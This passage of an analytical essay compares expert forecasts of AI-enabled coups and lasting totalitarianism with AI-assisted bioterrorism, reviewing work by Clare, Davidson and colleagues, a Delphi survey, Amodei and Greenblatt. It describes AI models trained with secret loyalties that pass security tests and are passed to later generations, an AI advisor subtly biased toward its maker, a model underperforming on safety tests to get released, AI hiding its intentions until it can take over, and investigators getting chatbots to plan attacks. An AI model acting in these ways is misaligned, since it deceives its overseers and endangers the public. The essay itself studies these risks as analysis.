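| Step 2 | A totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian: 3% | A leader or group tries to entrench its rule: 25% |
| Step 3 | The state uses AI to entrench its rule perpetually: 1% | The leader or group gains a decisive advantage over rivals and succeeds: 5% |
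| Result | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The last step, the 1%, lowers the first result the most. Without it, Clare's figures give a 0.3% chance of a totalitarian regime with unprecedented power. Such a regime could do enormous harm even if it fell after 50 years. The 1% is also the hardest of the three numbers to support. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Kim dynasty has ruled North Korea for more than 75, but neither had advanced AI.

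Clare says that foreign enemies, resistance at home and succession problems brought down past regimes, and that AI could help a dictator with all three. An AI system able to defeat foreign armies could probably also find dissidents, and it wouldn't die. So a regime that overcame one of these obstacles would be much more likely to overcome the others, and anyone who treated them as independent would underestimate the chance of lasting rule.

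The current result is about a hundred times the first one. The largest change is in the second step, which also has a new definition. The first version required a state to win a race to build the system, which left out companies and any government that copies or steals the technology later. The current version requires only that some leader or group try to entrench itself.

Even the new figure of 25% looks low. About half the world's countries are autocracies, and if AI made permanent rule possible, it would be surprising if no autocrat tried it over a century. Raising the 25% to 90% would bring the total to 1.1%. But many of the extra attempts would come from weaker rulers, so the 5% chance of success should be somewhat lower.

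Clare chose a low chance of success partly because he expects other countries to resist. His estimate therefore assumes that people will take the danger seriously, so it would be a mistake to use it as a reason to dismiss the danger.

In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), a newsletter about the article, Clare puts the chance at "much less than 1%" and mentions that others have gone as high as 5%. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different time periods. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% a century, close to Clare's current 0.3%. Caplan would presumably give this century less than an even share, since he expected world government to take several centuries.

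### Control of part of the future

Clare also describes how a totalitarian government could use AI to entrench itself in one large country without any advantage over foreign rivals. He thinks control of a single powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. His current calculation seems to leave this danger out, because its last step requires a decisive advantage.

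David Althaus, who has written about the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, objected on related grounds to the original estimate of 1 in 30,000 in a short forum post (*David Althaus's Shortform*). He agrees that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or most of humanity's future, but thinks control of a smaller part is much more likely and could still cause enormous suffering. Autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's output, and a naive extrapolation would give them the same share of the future. Clare expects most countries to oppose a totalitarian superpower, but Althaus replies that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea now do to some extent.

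He puts the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of the future and cause astronomical suffering indefinitely at "perhaps even more than 1%", though he says he hasn't thought about the number much. If such a regime controlled 20% of the future, a 1% chance would mean an expected loss of 0.2% of the future. That is about 60 times the loss implied by Clare's first estimate and slightly less than the loss implied by Clare's current one.

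The extrapolation from economic output is the weakest part of the argument. About a third of the world's people lived under communist regimes in the mid-1980s, and the Soviet bloc collapsed within a few years. Althaus's figure is more plausible if AI prevents that kind of collapse. The kind of regime that survives also matters, and he concedes that most people in China are probably doing fairly well.

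Righetti's bioterrorism model gave 14,000 expected deaths a year with advanced AI. Clare's current figure for lasting totalitarianism is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 32,000 a year. At that probability, one such regime would have to be as bad as about 450 million deaths to cause as much expected harm as bioterrorism does in Righetti's model. Using Clare's first figure, if it also covers a century, the regime would have to be as bad as 42 billion deaths, over five times the number of people alive.

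A regime that lasted thousands of years could rule far more than 42 billion people, but it might kill few of them. Caplan thought drugs or genetic engineering could make a population so docile that its rulers wouldn't need violence. He also wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. The comparison with bioterrorism therefore depends on how bad it is to live without freedom, and on whether to count people who haven't been born.

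### How AI could help a small group seize power

Clare's figures give little information about how a leader would get into a position to entrench their rule. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The paper describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. The three researchers consider systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

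Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to the leader alone. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival power grows. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what the robots should do when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots would then carry out an illegal order. Controlling part of the army this way could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

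AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. The head of an AI company could replace its engineers with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that same person. Each generation could build this loyalty into the next, until the company's AI was designing military systems that passed every security test but would attack when given the order. When Davidson and colleagues were writing, developers could already train a model to hide its intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took a lot of technical work, which other employees would probably have noticed, but they would no longer be there to notice it if AI did the research.

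One of the main uncertainties is whether auditors could still find a secret loyalty. They would have a better chance if they had AI as capable as the company's and full access to the model and its training data. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors might have neither.

The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI. The cost of training could drive out all but the largest developers, and the first developer to automate AI research could pull far ahead. Within the leading project, executives or officials might insist on using the most powerful systems without safeguards or monitoring. They could then hack the army's robots, secretly build weapons of their own, or use AI to plan a more traditional power grab through elections, propaganda and legal loopholes.

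These dangers reinforce one another. An AI workforce that obeys the head of a company could insert secret loyalties into later models, and exclusive access to the strongest AI would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to find.

Davidson and colleagues also give a reason to think Caplan's fear applies to AI. They think governments might merge AI projects to keep powerful systems from terrorists and rival states, and a single project would make a coup much easier. They advise against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If it would be too risky to publicly release AI that is good at strategy, they would instead share it with many people inside the company, its auditors, the legislature and other parts of government. This could prevent much of the danger from exclusive access without giving terrorists the same tools.

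Davidson and colleagues call the risk of extreme harm "significant" if nobody intervenes, and think countermeasures could reduce it to "very low levels", but give no probability for either. Their scenarios show that an AI-enabled coup is possible if AI becomes capable enough. Its probability also depends on whether armies deploy such systems, whether someone who could seize power wants to, and whether the checks on that person fail. They think many leaders would try only if an easy opportunity arose. If so, even modest safeguards could prevent a large share of attempts.

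### A change of priority

80,000 Hours rates work on stable totalitarianism as "sometimes recommended", below its top problems. Clare's article gives only one reason for the lower rating, that this outcome seems less likely than some other catastrophes. *Extreme power concentration*, a later 80,000 Hours profile, gives a broader danger the organisation's highest rating. It calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely" and the overall probability "high enough to be very concerning". Neither phrase can be compared with Clare's 0.3%.

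Part of the change comes from a broader definition of the bad outcome. The newer profile covers a small number of people gaining the power to make all the important decisions about the future, whether they are tyrants or a benevolent ruler under whom everyone is rich. That makes the outcome more likely than permanent totalitarianism, but probably less harmful on average.

The account of how power would become concentrated also differs. Clare mostly describes a dictator who uses AI to conquer rivals and crush resistance, while the newer profile starts with the automation of work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, so anyone with a large plan must persuade many others to help. If AI did the work, a small group could carry out such a plan without that help. Workers would also have no labour to withhold in a strike, and a government that got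 most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive. A company that automated AI research before its competitors might then gain a lasting lead. People who gained power this way could use it to gain more, without having to start as dictators or conquer anything.

The profile also connects the danger to AI systems seizing power for themselves, which 80,000 Hours rates as its top problem. Some conditions, such as AI running armies and governments, could help either the systems or the people who control them take over. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is fairly likely should therefore hesitate to dismiss an AI-enabled human takeover as far-fetched.

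This argument is stronger than Clare's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a totalitarian state being first to build the decisive AI system. But several of its steps could fail. Automated research might speed up progress only a little, competition might keep good AI cheap and widely available, and powerful people who stood to lose would resist. According to the profile, oversight can also shift the danger, since giving officials more control over AI companies makes it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

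The higher rating from 80,000 Hours reflects how few people work on the problem and how much they could achieve, as well as the size of the danger. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people trying to prevent AI-enabled concentration of power, so an extra person could make an unusually large difference.

### Why there are so few forecasts

A forecast can be scored only if people can later agree on whether the event happened. Caplan's forecast might take 2,000 years to settle. A question about a military coup in a rich democracy within ten years would be much easier to settle, but it would not cover many of the outcomes that worry 80,000 Hours.

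The profile on power concentration describes a hypothetical scenario in which a company called Apex automates AI research in 2029. The American government puts all US AI projects under a nine-seat council, and Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the AI that advises the council. By 2035, that AI drafts most proposals and subtly favours Apex. The company's executives could seize control of the council but don't need to. Careful observers might disagree about whether a few people had taken power, and none could say what day it happened. If the AI's bias were well hidden, they might not think to ask whether anyone had taken power.

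Past coups are also a poor guide to the risk of AI-enabled ones. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but almost none in mature democracies. If 25 such democracies had gone 80 years without one, for example, those 2,000 country-years would still be compatible with a risk of about 0.15% a year in each country, or 1.5% a decade. That estimate would cover only coups that need human soldiers. Nobody has yet staged a coup with robot soldiers, so we have no record from which to estimate how much AI adds to the risk.

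Experts' answers may also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that it would be able to automate all human occupations by 2116. These two descriptions of full automation produced dates almost 70 years apart, so forecasts of a "coup", a "power grab" and "extreme concentration of power" could easily differ by a factor of ten.

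Some researchers may also have held back for fear of doing harm. 80,000 Hours warns that detailed accounts of how a small group could take over might give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble to seize power before others do.

Forecasters could make progress by asking about conditions that would make a coup easier. For example, they could estimate the chance that a major army will deploy autonomous weapons that one person can command without anyone else's approval, or that one company will control most of the computing power used for frontier AI. They could then estimate how much each development would change the probability of a coup within ten years, much as Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts how the risk of an epidemic would change if AI matched a team of virologists.

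Researchers could also directly test one of the mechanisms, secret loyalty. One team would train a secret loyalty into a model, and a second team would try to find it without knowing whom the model served. If the second team usually failed, there would be a strong reason to raise estimates of the risk. Success would be a weaker reason to lower them, because a company's leader with much better AI might hide a loyalty more skilfully than the first team did.

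## Experts who have ranked both risks

The forecasts of bioterrorism and of AI-enabled dictatorship mostly come from different people, who used different time periods and measures of harm. A few surveys have asked the same respondents about both dangers, and the results were close to a tie. In an essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked the abuse of power as considerably more worrying.

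### The Delphi study

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and nearly all the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Each expert chose which of 24 risks they knew enough about to rate, and could explain their ratings in writing. In the later rounds, they saw the other experts' scores and anonymous comments and could revise their own.

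Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030. An expert who put 50 points on level 3 (substantial), 30 on level 4 (severe) and 20 on level 5 (catastrophic) would be giving catastrophe a 20% chance. Level 5 covered more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, and harms that are harder to count, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against it, and then assuming that they would take pragmatic and cost-effective ones.

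| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | 84 | 80 |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures (95% interval) | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic measures | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who chose it as one of their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

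Weapons and cyberattacks came out slightly ahead on every measure, but the lead is too small to mean much. If we treat the two sets of raters as independent, the difference of 3 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +12. The question about top concerns has the advantage that every expert could choose from all 24 risks, including those outside their own field. Weapons led there by about nine people if all 272 experts answered. (The published percentages fit 213 answers better, which would make it 57 people against 50.)

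The intervals also measure only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they don't account for errors shared by the whole profession.

Both probabilities look high compared with the forecasts in the last two sections. Superforecasters and biosecurity experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.2% or 0.3% a year, which is about 1% to 1.5% over five years. Stephen Clare put the chance of lasting totalitarianism at 0.3% over a century. The Delphi panel also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures, and it gave environmental harm the same 12% chance as weapons.

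Part of the explanation may be that the panel was unusually pessimistic. Some members had nominated themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. They also cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But the experts also rated a much wider range of events than epidemics and permanent dictatorships.

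### What the panel was rating

The researchers published a selection of the experts' comments, chosen partly because several people had expressed similar views. One expert thought AI-assisted cyberattacks already cost the world more than $20 billion a year. At that rate the total would reach $100 billion in five years, which would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. On power centralisation, one expert noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, most of them now AI companies, made up 38% of the index. Another worried that big AI companies would drive promising start-ups out of business and wipe out their investors, and rated this as severe because the losses could reach billions of dollars.

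None of these comments is about a terrorist or a dictator. We can't tell how much of the 21% and 18% comes from this kind of reasoning, but it could be a large share, since financial losses on this scale are much more common than events that kill a million people.

The way the items divide the subject also makes the two risks hard to compare. The weapons item covers armies as well as lone attackers and mentions lethal autonomous weapons, so an expert who feared that a government would build a drone army to put down protests might have given it a high score. An expert who feared mass surveillance and automated censorship could have chosen the item on disinformation and influence, which 22.1% of the panel named as a top concern. Fear of abuse by a powerful few could therefore raise the scores of at least three items, including the weapons item, which seems to represent misuse by many actors.

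Fear of terrorists could also raise the estimates under more than one heading. The panel gave its highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons. The researchers accept that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both headings. But dangerous capabilities also include political strategy and persuasion, which would help someone seize power. Adding the probabilities together wouldn't solve the problem, because the same catastrophe could count towards several headings.

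The severity scale causes more trouble because level 5 has no upper limit on deaths. A million deaths and authoritarian lock-in are both at level 5, but the researchers concede that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. If it is, and every other catastrophe in either category is as bad as a million deaths, power centralisation would have the higher expected harm if as few as one in 500 of its catastrophes were a lock-in. But a few pandemics that killed 100 million people would give weapons the higher expected harm again. The study measures how likely each risk is to reach level 5, but the ranking could depend almost entirely on how far beyond that level the worst outcomes go.

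An authoritarian takeover that falls short of lock-in counts only as level 4, the same level as events that kill up to a million people. An expert who expected AI to help a president abolish elections, but also expected the regime to fall eventually, should have rated this as severe, so the 18% figure would not include it.

The five-year period probably also lowers the score for power centralisation, because a new dictatorship would do most of its harm after 2030. Experts could count a lock-in from the day it began, but nobody in 2030 could easily tell a permanent dictatorship from one that would fall in 2035.

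The scores with pragmatic measures are even harder to interpret, because the experts may not all have had the same measures in mind. One wrote that the pragmatic answer to cyberattacks is for all sides to have the same capabilities, so that they reach a kind of equilibrium. Another could have been thinking of strict limits on who gets those capabilities, which would have the opposite effect on the concentration of power. So although the scores fell by nine points for weapons and seven for power, the difference may not mean that weapons are slightly easier to deal with.

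The researchers also didn't study the side effects of the measures. They asked who should deal with each risk, and for nearly every risk the experts gave the most responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, which are also the organisations best placed to abuse it. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. An expert could, without contradiction, want these companies to guard against terrorists and fear what they would do with the extra control. The two sets of scores can't show how many experts held both views or how those experts would balance them.

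The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk consider both dangers serious. Both were among the five most severe of the 24 risks, and they were the two most common top concerns. The study is very weak evidence about which danger is larger.

### Surveys of AI researchers

An older and much larger survey had questions that match the two risks better. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserved, including dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. For each of these two scenarios, about 73% chose substantial or extreme concern.

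Unlike the Delphi items, these questions specify who does the harm. An army's drones wouldn't count towards the first scenario, and a rise in inequality wouldn't count towards the second. But the second scenario is narrower than abuse by a powerful few, because it leaves out company executives and doesn't clearly include elected leaders who use AI to become authoritarian.

But experts can give two risks the same concern rating and still expect far more harm from one of them. Someone who thinks one danger is ten times as bad as the other can reasonably say that both deserve extreme concern. The percentages also combine answers of substantial and extreme concern.

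AI Impacts recruited the respondents from six leading venues for AI research, so they knew a lot about AI, but most had no special knowledge of terrorism or dictatorship. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The Delphi panel probably had the opposite bias. Both surveys still came close to a tie, which is some reason to think that neither bias produced that result. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these people still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

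The researchers also answered three years ago, 18 months before SecureBio announced that AI could match expert virologists on a written test, and well before AI companies began releasing models with special protections against biological misuse. Someone who has followed these developments might now worry more about dangerous groups, or about how much power the companies have gained.

In a smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The concerns they heard most often were the concentration of power and rapid AI progress behind closed doors. These answers seem to rank abuse by a powerful few as the greater risk, but some of the researchers also explained why certain remedies might turn out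 worse than the problem.

This result is unsurprising given the topic of the interviews. Field and colleagues asked 25 people about AI that automates AI research, and an obvious worry about such AI is that the first company to have it will pull far ahead of everyone else. The same people would probably have said much more about pathogens if they had been asked about AI that designs proteins.

### Amodei's ranking

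In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei discusses the risk that individuals and small groups might use AI for mass destruction, but argues that we should worry "likely substantially more so" about AI being misused to wield or seize power, probably by larger and more established actors. He is writing about AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies at once, which he thinks could be only a year or two away but might take longer.

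He explains in a footnote why he fears different actors for each kind of harm. To seize power, an actor has to become stronger than everyone who would resist, so the most dangerous actors are those who are already powerful or have the best AI. Destruction doesn't require much strength if attacking is far easier than defending. In that case, the danger comes from the large number of possible attackers, most of whom are small.

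This seems right, but it only tells us whom to watch for each danger, not why seizing power is the greater one. Amodei never fully compares the two, so we have to infer his reasons from his description of what an AI-enabled regime could do. An autocrat with AI would no longer depend on people who might refuse inhumane orders. AI could also compile a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, and shape citizens' opinions over years of personal conversation. If one country's AI were far ahead, that country might be able to dominate all the others, and it could extend its lead by using its AI to build better AI. The result could be a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

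On most views, the worst dictatorship would be worse than an attack that killed several million people. But Amodei also discusses mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural ones. Natural organisms might be unable to digest them, and he writes that in the worst case they could destroy all life on Earth. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI might help someone create them. If so, the worst act of destruction would be at least as bad as the worst dictatorship, and his ranking must depend on a belief that dictatorship is much more likely.

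He may well be right, because several governments already want more control over their citizens and almost nobody wants to end all life. He gives no probability for either outcome, though, and he warns near the start of the essay that nothing in it is meant to communicate certainty or even likelihood. He knows the technology very well, but his ranking rests on judgment rather than a calculation others could check.

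He considers replies from people less worried about the seizure of power. Nuclear weapons might deter an AI-equipped conqueror, but he fears AI could find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A takeover that relied on surveillance and propaganda might also never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. Countries could develop defences against drones and hacking, but he thinks these would work only if the defenders had comparably strong AI.

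The third reply is that several countries with powerful AI would keep one another in check. Amodei answers that they could still divide the world into blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government repressing its own people. Foreign rivals might prevent a conquest but do nothing to protect the citizens of a dictatorship, who would have no such AI.

### Whom he fears most

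Amodei ranks the actors that worry him by severity, based on their access to AI, political power and history of repression.

1. The Chinese Communist Party comes first. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government is autocratic and already uses AI for surveillance.
2. Democracies with strong AI industries are next. He wants them to have AI-powered weapons and intelligence tools to defend themselves, but these tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its forces on its own people.
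3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres follow. Most can't build frontier models, but they could seize the data centres and run such models on them.
4. AI companies are last. They have the computing power, the best models and the most expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash.

He calls it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies when he runs one. He ranks them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

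This underestimates companies if a secret loyalty is feasible. If the head of an AI company could hide one in a country's military systems, as Davidson and colleagues fear, the company would not need a state's infrastructure of its own. It could take over the country's, and nothing would look suspicious until its head gave the order.

Amodei's ranking also suits his company, Anthropic. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also wants democracies to use AI for defence, and Anthropic supplies it to American defence and intelligence agencies. Someone who ran a Chinese AI company, or had no stake in any AI company, might have produced a different list.

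These interests are a reason to check his arguments, but they don't refute them. For example, China's government combines strong AI with autocracy and mass surveillance, regardless of his interests. Amodei also asks for more scrutiny of companies like his own. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

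Self-interest does less to explain why he ranks the abuse of power above destruction by terrorists. A company that sells access to closed models benefits from the fear of terrorists, because that fear is a reason to keep the strongest models closed. The fear that a company or government will abuse its control of AI is a reason to restrict Anthropic and its customers. It helps Anthropic only when the government is foreign, because helping the company stay ahead then looks like a way to protect freedom.

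He recommends denying chips to the actor he fears most, but this would give more power to the democracies he ranks second. He recognizes this, and compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he wants to ensure that no handful of people can command a drone army without the cooperation of others. These limits might not hold, since the governments they bind would have to enforce them.

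Amodei considers abuse by large actors the greater danger, but he doesn't conclude that dangerous AI should be widely available. He proposes to counter an autocracy's data centres with a coalition of democracies that has better ones, and a citizen running a model on a home computer would add little to that coalition. He also wants AI companies to block help with biological weapons, and would support a law requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. But he warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Someone can therefore rank abuse by a powerful few as the greater danger and still favour limits on access, as long as they think other checks can restrain those who keep it.

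Amodei may also disagree with the Delphi panel less than the rankings suggest. He treats autonomous weapons mainly as a tool for seizing power, while the panel had to rate them together with terrorism and cyberattacks. Moving a government's drone army from one category to the other could easily reverse a lead of 3 percentage points. The panel was also judging risks up to 2030, and it did not have to assume AI as capable as the kind Amodei describes. An expert who thought cyberattacks were the more likely catastrophe by 2030 could still agree with him that dictatorship is the greater danger once such AI exists.

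## Two cost-benefit judgments on open-weight models

Amodei's essay proposes many defences against terrorists and autocrats but never mentions open-weight models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, objects that most of these defences, including refusals and monitoring, fail once anyone can download a capable model.

Two writers accept that open-weight models could get people killed, but advise against campaigning to stop their release. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects many deaths but thinks openness will help prevent something worse. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects the first disasters to be small enough for governments to react in time.

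### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025 Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Its main worry was biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, roughly ten times the average yearly death toll of terrorism since 1970.

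Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt takes COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, as his model, and thinks open weights would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000, either the probability or the average death toll has to be higher:

| Added chance of a pandemic per year | Average deaths per pandemic | Expected deaths per year |
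|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.15% | 30 million | 45,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 |
| 0.15% | 67 million | 100,000 |

Greenblatt stresses that the harm is heavy-tailed, so he probably has a higher average toll in mind. Suppose the added chance is 0.15% and one in 30 of these pandemics kills a billion people, while the rest kill 30 million. The expected toll is then about 93,000 deaths a year, more than half of them from the billion-death pandemics. He also worries that a widely reported attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. Either effect could close the gap, but he doesn't quantify them.

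He calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Vasco Grilo asked whether any model supported the figure. Greenblatt answered that more formal models based on expert surveys existed but weren't public yet. Righetti's later model has a higher added probability and a much lower death toll per epidemic, so it supports the rough scale of Greenblatt's estimate better than it supports the inputs he used.

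Grilo also compared the estimate with the historical average. Epidemics killed about 0.0287% of the world's population per year from 1900 to 2023, which would be 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Another 100,000 deaths a year would raise that by about 4%. The comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't test the estimate, because natural epidemics provide no evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

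Greenblatt's figure is also a marginal risk, relative to a world in which capable models stay closed and have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. There is some evidence that closure helps. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported their accounts. Anthropic could not have monitored them if they had been running an open model at home.

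But closed models' safeguards can fail too. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If closed models would also help bioterrorists, open ones add fewer deaths than Greenblatt thought. However, the investigators' plans involved a bombing and the electrical grid, and companies may guard more carefully against helping with biological attacks.

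It is also unclear when models reach the level he has in mind. In June 2025 he thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, used skilfully, was already above the companies' thresholds. The later laboratory trial with beginners suggests o3 wasn't.

### Why he doesn't oppose release

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. The deaths would then cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, releasing the weights would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1% more than keeping the same model closed. He doubts it would, so he would consider release harmful if these were the only effects.

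The risk that AI systems take over changes his mind. He puts it at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, counting takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce the takeover risk by letting researchers outside the companies retrain powerful models and study their internal workings. They could also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

A very small reduction would be enough. Twenty percent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, and three years of open models at this level would cause 300,000 deaths by his estimate. Release would therefore save lives overall if it reduced the 1.6 billion by more than about one part in 5,000. Someone who expected AI to kill only 0.1% of humanity, or about 8 million people, would need a reduction of nearly 4%.

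However, an effect of one part in 5,000 is far too small to measure, and openness could easily raise the risk of takeover instead of lowering it. Greenblatt concedes that open models could help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. If openness raised the expected deaths from takeover by one part in 5,000, it would cause twice as many expected deaths in total as it does through bioterrorism alone. For anyone who shares his view of takeover, the judgment depends mainly on whether openness makes takeover more or less likely, and the 100,000 deaths a year hardly affect it. He says he hasn't fully justified his answer to that question.

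Abuse by a powerful few plays only a small part in Greenblatt's argument. He mentions coups as one of the risks that greater public awareness would reduce, but doesn't claim that people with open models could resist one. Clare currently estimates the risk of lasting totalitarianism at about 1 in 32,000 a year. Even if open weights eliminated that risk, the regime would have to be as bad as 3.2 billion deaths for the benefit to offset 100,000 deaths a year. Less extreme seizures of power are more likely, and preventing them would add to the benefit, but Greenblatt doesn't estimate how much openness would help.

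He thinks release would probably become harmful once models could do any of the following:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast
- copy themselves, obtain resources and keep running without human help
- speed up research on new biological weapons, though he is less certain about this level than about AI research

He would also oppose a release that revealed important training methods competitors didn't already know. If AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, open weights would add much less. If people had basically solved the problem of AI systems pursuing their own aims, he might favour releasing even very capable models, depending on the danger from bioweapons.

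Greenblatt won't campaign for release, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thinks a company that released such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial body such as a citizens' assembly had made the decision. But he thinks people worried about takeover should not campaign against release either, partly because open models are popular and the fight would be politically damaging.

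He does want developers to remove virology data from training, and guesses this could cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thinks better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk at this level. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a report in *Science* listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If data filtering halved the risk and screening halved it again, the expected toll would fall to 25,000 a year without anyone having to close a model.

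### Replies to Greenblatt

One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Small models will become dangerous later than large ones, and developers can remove biology data from them at less commercial cost. A developer could therefore provide most of the research benefit with much less risk by releasing only the smaller models. Others pointed out that researchers do use some fairly large models and will probably use larger ones in future. The objection is still serious, because it weakens Greenblatt's main reason for tolerating the deaths.

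Another reader noted that terrorists don't seem to use the many ideas available for cheap and devastating attacks, such as those the security expert Bruce Schneier collected in a contest. Greenblatt agreed that this greatly reduces the risk, but he had assumed only a low probability of a pandemic, and a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce that probability.

Several replies concerned the larger risks that openness is supposed to reduce. A wave of bioterrorism might make governments less able to think clearly about AI when it mattered most. A model could also deliberately underperform on its safety tests so that its developer would release it, and then spread out of control.

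One reader observed that North Korea probably can't build a frontier model but might be able to retrain one that somebody else had released. The February post similarly claims that China, Russia and other authoritarian governments already use open models for surveillance. If so, open weights help some of the powerful few as well as their opponents, and we can't count the spread of power as a pure benefit.

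### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander (2026) begins *Open Questions On Open Weights* with politics. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but eagerly reacts, or overreacts, after one happens, and cites the attacks of September 2001 and COVID-19. In his view, anyone who calls for restrictions too early will use up a lot of political capital and lose, so people should call for them early only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

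He thinks a response would come too late to stop an AI takeover, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. But he expects that criminals who use open models for hacking will do billions of dollars of damage long before they could destroy the internet, and that governments will then step in. Alternatively, defenders with their own AI may cope, in which case no ban is needed.

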